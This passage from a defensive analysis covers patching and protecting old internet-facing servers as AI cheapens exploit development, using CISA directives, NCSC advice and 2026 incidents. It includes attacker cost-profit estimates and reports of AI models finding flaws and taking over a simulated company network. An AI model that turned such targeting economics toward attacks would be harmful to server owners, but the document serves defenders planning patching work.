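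AI weakens the case for waiting to patch because it can make the first attacks come sooner. The mass attack on PaperCut servers began five days after the company's warning. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that in October 2026, attackers tried to exploit two critical flaws in PHP on the same day the fixes came out. Details of the flaws had leaked early, so AI may not explain that speed. But anyone who waited ten days to patch in either case left an exposed server open to attack.

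These flaws were unusually dangerous, and attackers still ignore most others. Waiting a few days to test a patch can be sensible when attackers are unlikely to exploit the flaw, but owners now have less reason to trust predictions of this that are based on how hard it is for people to write an exploit.

An owner who is three years behind gains little from more delay, since other users have had plenty of time to find problems with the missed patches. The main risk of updating is that three years of changes at once may break old programs the business depends on, and updating usually gets harder the longer the owner waits.

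### The outages of November 2026

The PHP flaws show how disruptive urgent patching can be. The flaws, which researchers found with the help of AI, let a stranger run code on a web server. EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took supporting services offline until it could patch them safely, even though nothing was wrong with the patches. The article lists fixed releases for PHP 8.2 to 8.5, so a site on an older version would have needed a larger upgrade to get one of them.

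The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had more trouble. Its internal network for classified communication began to fail on 17 November, and the disruption lasted three days. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the PHP patches. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up when you patch them as expected". The agency closed its headquarters to most employees on the first evening, but a source told Matishak that classified national security work continued throughout.

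The NSA itself said that the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. Both explanations can be true, because an organisation can install an urgent fix during planned maintenance. The network failed almost four weeks after the fixes came out, so the outage is better evidence that patching can take a network down than that rushing the patch was to blame.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes other large failures that month at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US aviation authority, but nobody has officially blamed security patches for these failures. Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade and later found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had started installing in the summer. Apple blamed an internal update, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The US government found no sign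 that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them.

These failures still give owners reason to be nervous about changing a system that works. After the outages, former security officials warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*). Microsoft also now issues far more fixes than before, so owners have more changes to test.

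A failed patch is usually easier to recover from than a break-in. The owner knows when the trouble started and can often restore the earlier version. After a break-in, someone has to work out what the intruder took or changed, and whether the backups are safe. Beattie and colleagues mention an exception, a patch that damages files for a year before anyone notices.

### Which servers face the biggest change?

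The next table applies the attacker's formula to four groups of servers. Each group has 500 machines, with the same assumptions as before of $2 per attempt, a 20% chance of success and a $100 value. For the unknown flaw, the assumed cost also includes finding it, for a total of $60,000 with experts and $5,000 with AI.

| Situation | Profit when experts write exploits | Profit when AI writes exploits |
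|---|---|---|
| Known flaw with a public exploit | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Known flaw without a public exploit | −$21,000 | $7,000 |
| Unknown flaw in abandoned software | −$51,000 | $4,000 |
| Server that the internet cannot reach | No direct attack | No direct attack |

A server with a known flaw and a reliable public exploit was already a profitable target, so AI changes the chance of an attack relatively little. It could still make an attack more harmful, for example if an agent searches the stolen email or gets past a setting that would have stopped a script. Owners of such servers already had reason to patch before AI. If they weighed the cost of patching against the expected loss and decided not to patch, they probably underestimated the chance of a break-in or the resulting loss.

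AI should raise the risk most for servers with a known flaw but no public exploit, because the cost of developing one is often the main obstacle to attacking them. The increase should be greatest for products with too few users to justify paying an expert, but enough to justify an exploit that costs a few thousand dollars. Products with even fewer users could become targets if attackers expect the servers to give access to valuable data.

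Attackers may not have acted on this yet, since neither VulnCheck's figures nor the known AI-assisted campaigns show a shift to such flaws. The estimate of $100 per server may be too low for obscure products, or attackers may have plenty of better targets. If they run short of those, obscure products would become more attractive.

To exploit an unknown flaw in abandoned software, an attacker also has to find it, and the search may fail. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* describes an early test on 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. A language model reported 54 flaws for a total of $270. People checked the reports and confirmed 19 flaws, three of them serious. That is $90 per serious flaw, not counting the work of checking reports or writing an exploit. In 2025 the researchers judged that such attacks were probably not yet profitable. They told the developers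 about the flaws, but only one replied and fixed the problem.

Forescout's 2026 search of networking software cost only $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw, so price may now be less of an obstacle to finding unknown flaws. Because a search can still fail, the risk from unknown flaws probably rises less than the risk from known ones. But if it does rise, the owner is worse off, because no patch is coming. The owner then has to weigh the risk against the cost of replacing the server or shielding it from attackers, and replacement can cost far more than a patch.

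AI changes the direct risk least for servers that cannot be reached from the internet. An attacker gains nothing from an exploit that cannot reach the server, however little it costs to develop. Owners of these servers can usually take longer to test patches than owners of public web servers can.

But an intruder who gets into another machine on the same network may be able to reach that server from inside. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network from within at a median cost of $168. If moving through a real network becomes that cheap, the safety of an old internal server will depend on how secure the exposed machines are and how well the network separates them from it.

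## What can the owner of an old server do, and does it work?

The owner of an old server can take it off the internet, patch it, replace it or put barriers around it. None of these options is new, as the NCSC acknowledged in advice it published on 1 December 2026, after two AI models solved the Zero Energy test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC wants organisations to expose less to the internet and patch what remains exposed "within hours (rather than days)".

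The NCSC thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could already break into some British company networks. It expects models that anyone can download to become about as capable during 2027, and thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date. But it warns against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation today.

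### Finding what is exposed

Owners can't protect servers they have forgotten. CISA, the FBI and the NCSC advise owners to scan their networks for undocumented devices and to keep a list showing when support for each device ends. KBY Technologies suggests naming a person responsible for every service reachable from the internet, and marking those that nobody could patch within a day.

Defining what counts as exposed can be hard. CISA tells US agencies to tag every machine that someone outside the agency's network can reach at a public internet address. runZero, a company that sells software for finding such machines, says there is still much to debate about the definition.

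Listing vulnerable servers doesn't fix them. Thousands of Exchange servers stayed vulnerable for weeks after Microsoft released a fix in August, even though anyone could find them with a scan.

### Taking the server off the internet

Strangers can't directly attack a server they can't reach, even through flaws that nobody has found yet. No patch protects against as much, and the owner can cut off access without the software maker's help. The NCSC therefore puts this step first, telling owners to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it. It also suggests moving many of the remaining systems behind a central login system or a VPN, a private connection that only approved users can open.

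Admitting only approved users is much safer than blocking the addresses of known attackers, which made no significant difference in Unit 42's decoy experiment.

Some servers have to stay reachable, such as those that host a shop's website or accept mail from strangers. The owner can often still expose less, for example by restricting webmail and administrator pages to staff. If an old website no longer changes, the owner can publish a copy as plain pages from a supported server, without running the old PHP code.

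A neglected VPN can also let attackers in. CISA, the FBI and the NCSC list VPN gateways among the devices that government-backed attackers exploit once support ends. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reports that edge devices and VPNs were the target in 22% of the cases in Verizon's 2025 report where attackers exploited a flaw, up from 3% a year earlier. Owners had fully patched barely half of the flaws that attackers used against such equipment. Moving ten old applications behind one VPN still helps, because one well-known product is easier to keep up to date than ten old ones, but someone has to install the VPN's updates.

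### How fast do owners patch?

Patching closes flaws that the maker has fixed, but not flaws that nobody has reported, and it doesn't remove an intruder who got in earlier. It can still help after attacks have begun, as the SharePoint case showed.

Most owners patch far more slowly than the NCSC would like. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. That median probably covers only the flaws that owners fully fixed, since those were far fewer than half of the total. If so, 43 days understates how slowly owners patch.

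CISA lists these flaws because attackers are using them, so owners had more reason to patch them quickly than almost any others. The median number of KEV flaws that an organisation had to patch also rose sharply. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes the more than a billion repair records that the security company Qualys contributed to the study, and says that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. Qualys sells tools for this work, but the figures suggest that telling owners to try harder won't be enough.

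An owner who took 43 days to install the 2026 PaperCut fix would have left the server vulnerable for 38 days after the mass attack started.

### CISA's rule for what to fix first

Few organisations could install every fix within hours, so they have to choose which to install first. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, a rule for making that choice. It is compulsory for US federal civilian agencies but does not cover national security systems. CISA (2026) recommends the approach to other organisations too.

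According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the deadline depends on four questions:

- Can people reach the machine from the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the machine, or only partial control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency mainly has to work out whether its machine is exposed. The table shows the deadlines in calendar days and is based on the full versions in DePinto and Wang's *How CISA’s BOD 26-04 changes vulnerability prioritization* and Netzer's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

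| In KEV? | Can attackers automate it? | Control gained | Deadline if exposed | Deadline if not exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and a check for intruders | 3 days and a check for intruders |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and a check for intruders | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
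| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next upgrade |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the machine, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington.

A flaw can get the three-day deadline without meeting all four conditions. For example, an agency has three days to fix a flaw on an exposed server if attackers could exploit the flaw automatically to take full control, even if it isn't in the KEV catalogue and nobody is known to have exploited it. This is sensible if AI can turn a fix into an exploit within hours, because attackers may break in before CISA lists the flaw.

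The check for intruders matters because an owner could install the patch and leave an intruder inside the server. CISA's guidance tells agencies to save evidence that would disappear when the machine is switched off, install the critical patches within 24 hours of the flaw's listing, and report what they found within 72 hours. A small firm would probably need to hire somebody to do this.

AI may also make some of CISA's answers out of date. Exploiting a flaw might require adapting to each server, which an AI agent can do but a script can't. FedRAMP (2026), the US government programme that certifies cloud services, tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. When an exposed server has a flaw that isn't in KEV, changing the answer on automation from no to yes shortens the deadline from 14 days to three if the attacker would gain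 total control, and from 60 days to 14 if control would be partial.

A low-priority flaw can also become urgent as soon as CISA adds it to the catalogue. According to Compliance Hub (2026), this happened in August 2026 to flaws from 2015 and 2019. The 2019 flaw, in Microsoft's SQL Server database, got a three-day deadline. The 2015 flaw got two weeks, because it is useful only to somebody who already has access to the machine. These cases show why an owner who postpones a repair should keep a record of it, though two are too few to show that attackers are turning to old flaws in general.

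Another weakness is that the rule judges each flaw separately. Securin, which sells its own system for ranking flaws, describes two flaws outside the KEV catalogue, one on an exposed web server and one inside the network. An agency could postpone repairing either one, but an attacker on the internet could combine them to take control of the agency's Windows accounts.

### Are three-day deadlines realistic?

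Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects frequent three-day deadlines and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. His employer, runZero, calls the task "Herculean" for systems as large as the federal government's, though it thinks AI makes the attempt necessary. In June, runZero counted 31 flaws in the KEV catalogue with a three-day deadline and expected the number to rise quickly.

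CISA says most flaws can wait. Chris Butera, a senior official there, told reporters that at one large agency the three-day deadline applied to just 1% of vulnerabilities, while 60% could wait until the next upgrade. Putting off the less urgent fixes should let staff make the urgent ones sooner.

This is a good answer to the worry about the total workload, although it relies on one agency. It is less informative about speed. If an agency had 50,000 open vulnerabilities, 1% would still be 500. Postponing other repairs also doesn't remove the need for a department's permission to restart a system, and coordination was the most common cause of delay in the hospital systems that Dissanayake et al. studied.

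Agencies don't have to follow the new deadlines until 7 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. CISA was already setting very short deadlines in emergencies. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 27 October that agencies had until that Thursday to deal with the flaws. An earlier directive on KEV flaws required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

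Even if agencies succeed, most private owners may not. Verizon's median of 43 days is about 14 times CISA's shortest deadline, and a small firm gets no help from CISA and is under no order to comply.

### Replacing what nobody can patch

Patching deadlines don't help much once the maker has stopped issuing patches. CISA's BOD 26-02, issued in February 2026, covers some unsupported products, namely edge devices such as firewalls, routers and VPN gateways, which sit on the boundary of a network. The table lists the steps, as described by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, and the months in which they are due.

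| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software to a supported version, if there is one and it wouldn't disrupt critical work |
| May 2026 | Tell CISA which devices they have from its list of high-risk unsupported products |
| February 2027 | Remove the listed devices whose support has ended, and report all other edge devices that are unsupported or will be within a year |
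| August 2027 | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| February 2028 | Have a permanent process that finds ageing devices and removes them before support ends |

CISA gives agencies up to 18 months to remove a device and three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. Replacement takes longer because an agency has to find the money, buy new equipment and move everything that depended on the old device. The directive exempts equipment that controls physical processes (operational technology), which can be especially hard to replace.

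In the meantime, CISA, the FBI and the NCSC advise owners to install the last supported version of the software. That version closes the flaws fixed up to its release, but not those found later.

The reasoning behind BOD 26-02, which covers network equipment, also applies to an Exchange 2019 server. Replacing the server removes the old flaws and gives the owner access to new fixes. The owner still has to install those fixes, and new software has its own flaws, as the Apache case showed. If nobody maintains the replacement, the owner will be in the same position again within a few years.

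Most old software may leave the internet by being replaced, as the study of Ollama servers suggested, but businesses can be much more reluctant to give up a server.

Money is the main obstacle for many owners. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI, and calls for urgent investment. A small charity or school that bought cheap technology because it couldn't afford anything else will find that advice hard to follow.

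### Shielding and isolating

An owner who can't yet disconnect or replace a server can put a filter in front of it, such as a web application firewall, which stopped one attack on a PaperCut server. The filter can temporarily protect the server while the owner waits for a patch or prepares a replacement.

A filter leaves the flaw in place, so an attacker can still get in by using a form of the attack that the filter doesn't recognise, and AI agents are good at trying variations. One case of a firewall working is little evidence of how often the method works, especially since the PaperCut attacker had thousands of addresses to choose from and no particular need to get past a filter.

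US rules allow this kind of protection in some cases. Under FedRAMP, a cloud provider may not need to fix a flaw completely if it makes the flaw impossible to exploit automatically or to reach from the internet. An owner relying on this should test whether the protection works, since the flaw will become exploitable again if someone later changes a setting.

Isolation protects the rest of the network but not the old server itself, whose data are still at risk. The owner limits which other machines the server can contact and which accounts work both on it and on the rest of the network, so an intruder who takes over the server has difficulty going further. This matters most for an old server that has to remain public. The barriers have to be strong, since models got through the Zero Energy network despite its security controls.

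The NCSC asks owners whether they could detect suspicious activity on an exposed system, isolate the system and recover it. It recommends tested backups and, for important accounts, logins that require more than a password. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to record and analyse events on their computers and networks, which can help them identify and remove compromised servers. The NCSC thinks attacks by the latest models would probably be detectable, but detection protects only owners who have someone to read the alerts and respond.

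### Three invented servers

These examples apply CISA's rule to servers outside the government, whose owners could choose to follow it voluntarily.

Suppose a small company runs its website on supported software, and the maker has just released a fix for a flaw that lets strangers take full control of the server. Attackers could automate the attack, but the flaw isn't in CISA's KEV catalogue. Because the server is exposed to the internet, the company should install the fix within three days. If CISA adds the flaw to the catalogue, the company should also check for intruders. If the flaw gave only partial control, the company would have 14 days to install the fix while the flaw was unlisted, or three days once it was listed.

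An engineering firm has a VPN gateway whose maker ended support two years ago. CISA adds a flaw in the gateway to the catalogue, and attackers can exploit it automatically to gain total control. The rule gives the firm three days and requires a check for intruders, but there is no fix to install. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) reports that agencies can also meet the deadline by disabling the affected system or taking it off the internet. The firm should therefore disconnect the gateway, even if employees can't work from home until a new one arrives.

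Before CISA listed that flaw, the rule might have given the firm no deadline. BOD 26-04 sets deadlines for vulnerabilities with a CVE, and an abandoned product can have dangerous flaws that nobody has reported. So it makes sense to replace the gateway before a particular flaw becomes urgent, as BOD 26-02 requires of agencies.

The third server runs an old stock-control application that only a warehouse's own staff use, so the owner moves it behind a VPN. Suppose it has a flaw that isn't in KEV, and attackers could automate an exploit that gives them total control. The move changes the deadline from three days to 60. If attackers couldn't automate the exploit, the move would change the deadline from 14 days to the next upgrade.

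Taking a machine off the public internet is a fairly small change with a large benefit. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that it can extend the deadlines for 76.7% of the machine's CVEs. The table suggests an even larger share, because every flaw outside the KEV catalogue gets a later deadline when the machine isn't exposed. Tenable may be counting only the flaws whose deadlines move to the next upgrade.

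Even behind the VPN, the warehouse application still has a three-day deadline for any KEV flaw that attackers can automate to gain total control, because an intruder on an employee's computer could use the flaw from inside. If the owner never plans to upgrade the application, flaws left for the "next upgrade" will never be fixed. The owner should either set a date for replacing it or accept that its flaws will stay open and protect the rest of the network accordingly.

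### Can owners use AI to repair old systems?

Defenders can use AI too, but there is little evidence that it helps the owners of old servers. According to Martin, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued in September 2026 that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, and he expected AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggled to keep up. Owners have more to lose from an AI agent's mistakes, because crashing the company's mail server causes an outage, while an attacker who crashes a stranger's server can move on to the next.

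The NCSC's Richard Horne said in November that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to Martin. Horne said the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. But these fixes come from the software's maintainers, and they help only owners who run a version that receives them and who install the update. The same is true of Microsoft's record number of fixes.

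An owner could also use AI to search an abandoned program for flaws. Forescout's study suggests that this can be cheap, but finding flaws in the discontinued devices it covered did not produce a fix. The owner would have to write one, or at least restrict access to the faulty feature.

Writing a fix is more practical for open-source software. If the developers have fixed a newer version of the program, an AI agent could study that fix and make a similar change to the old version. Attackers can already use AI to compare the two versions, and an owner could do the same. This wouldn't work for a product such as Exchange, because the owner doesn't have the source code. Even with the code, a faulty repair might leave the flaw open or break something else, and the owner would have to repeat the work for every new flaw.

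The owner may do better to use AI to move the old application to supported software. For a website stuck on PHP 7, for instance, an agent could find the code that fails on a current version of PHP, rewrite it and run tests. The owner could then install PHP's new fixes as they come out, instead of having to produce them. The owner would still need someone who knows what the old application is supposed to do, since its tests may be incomplete or missing.
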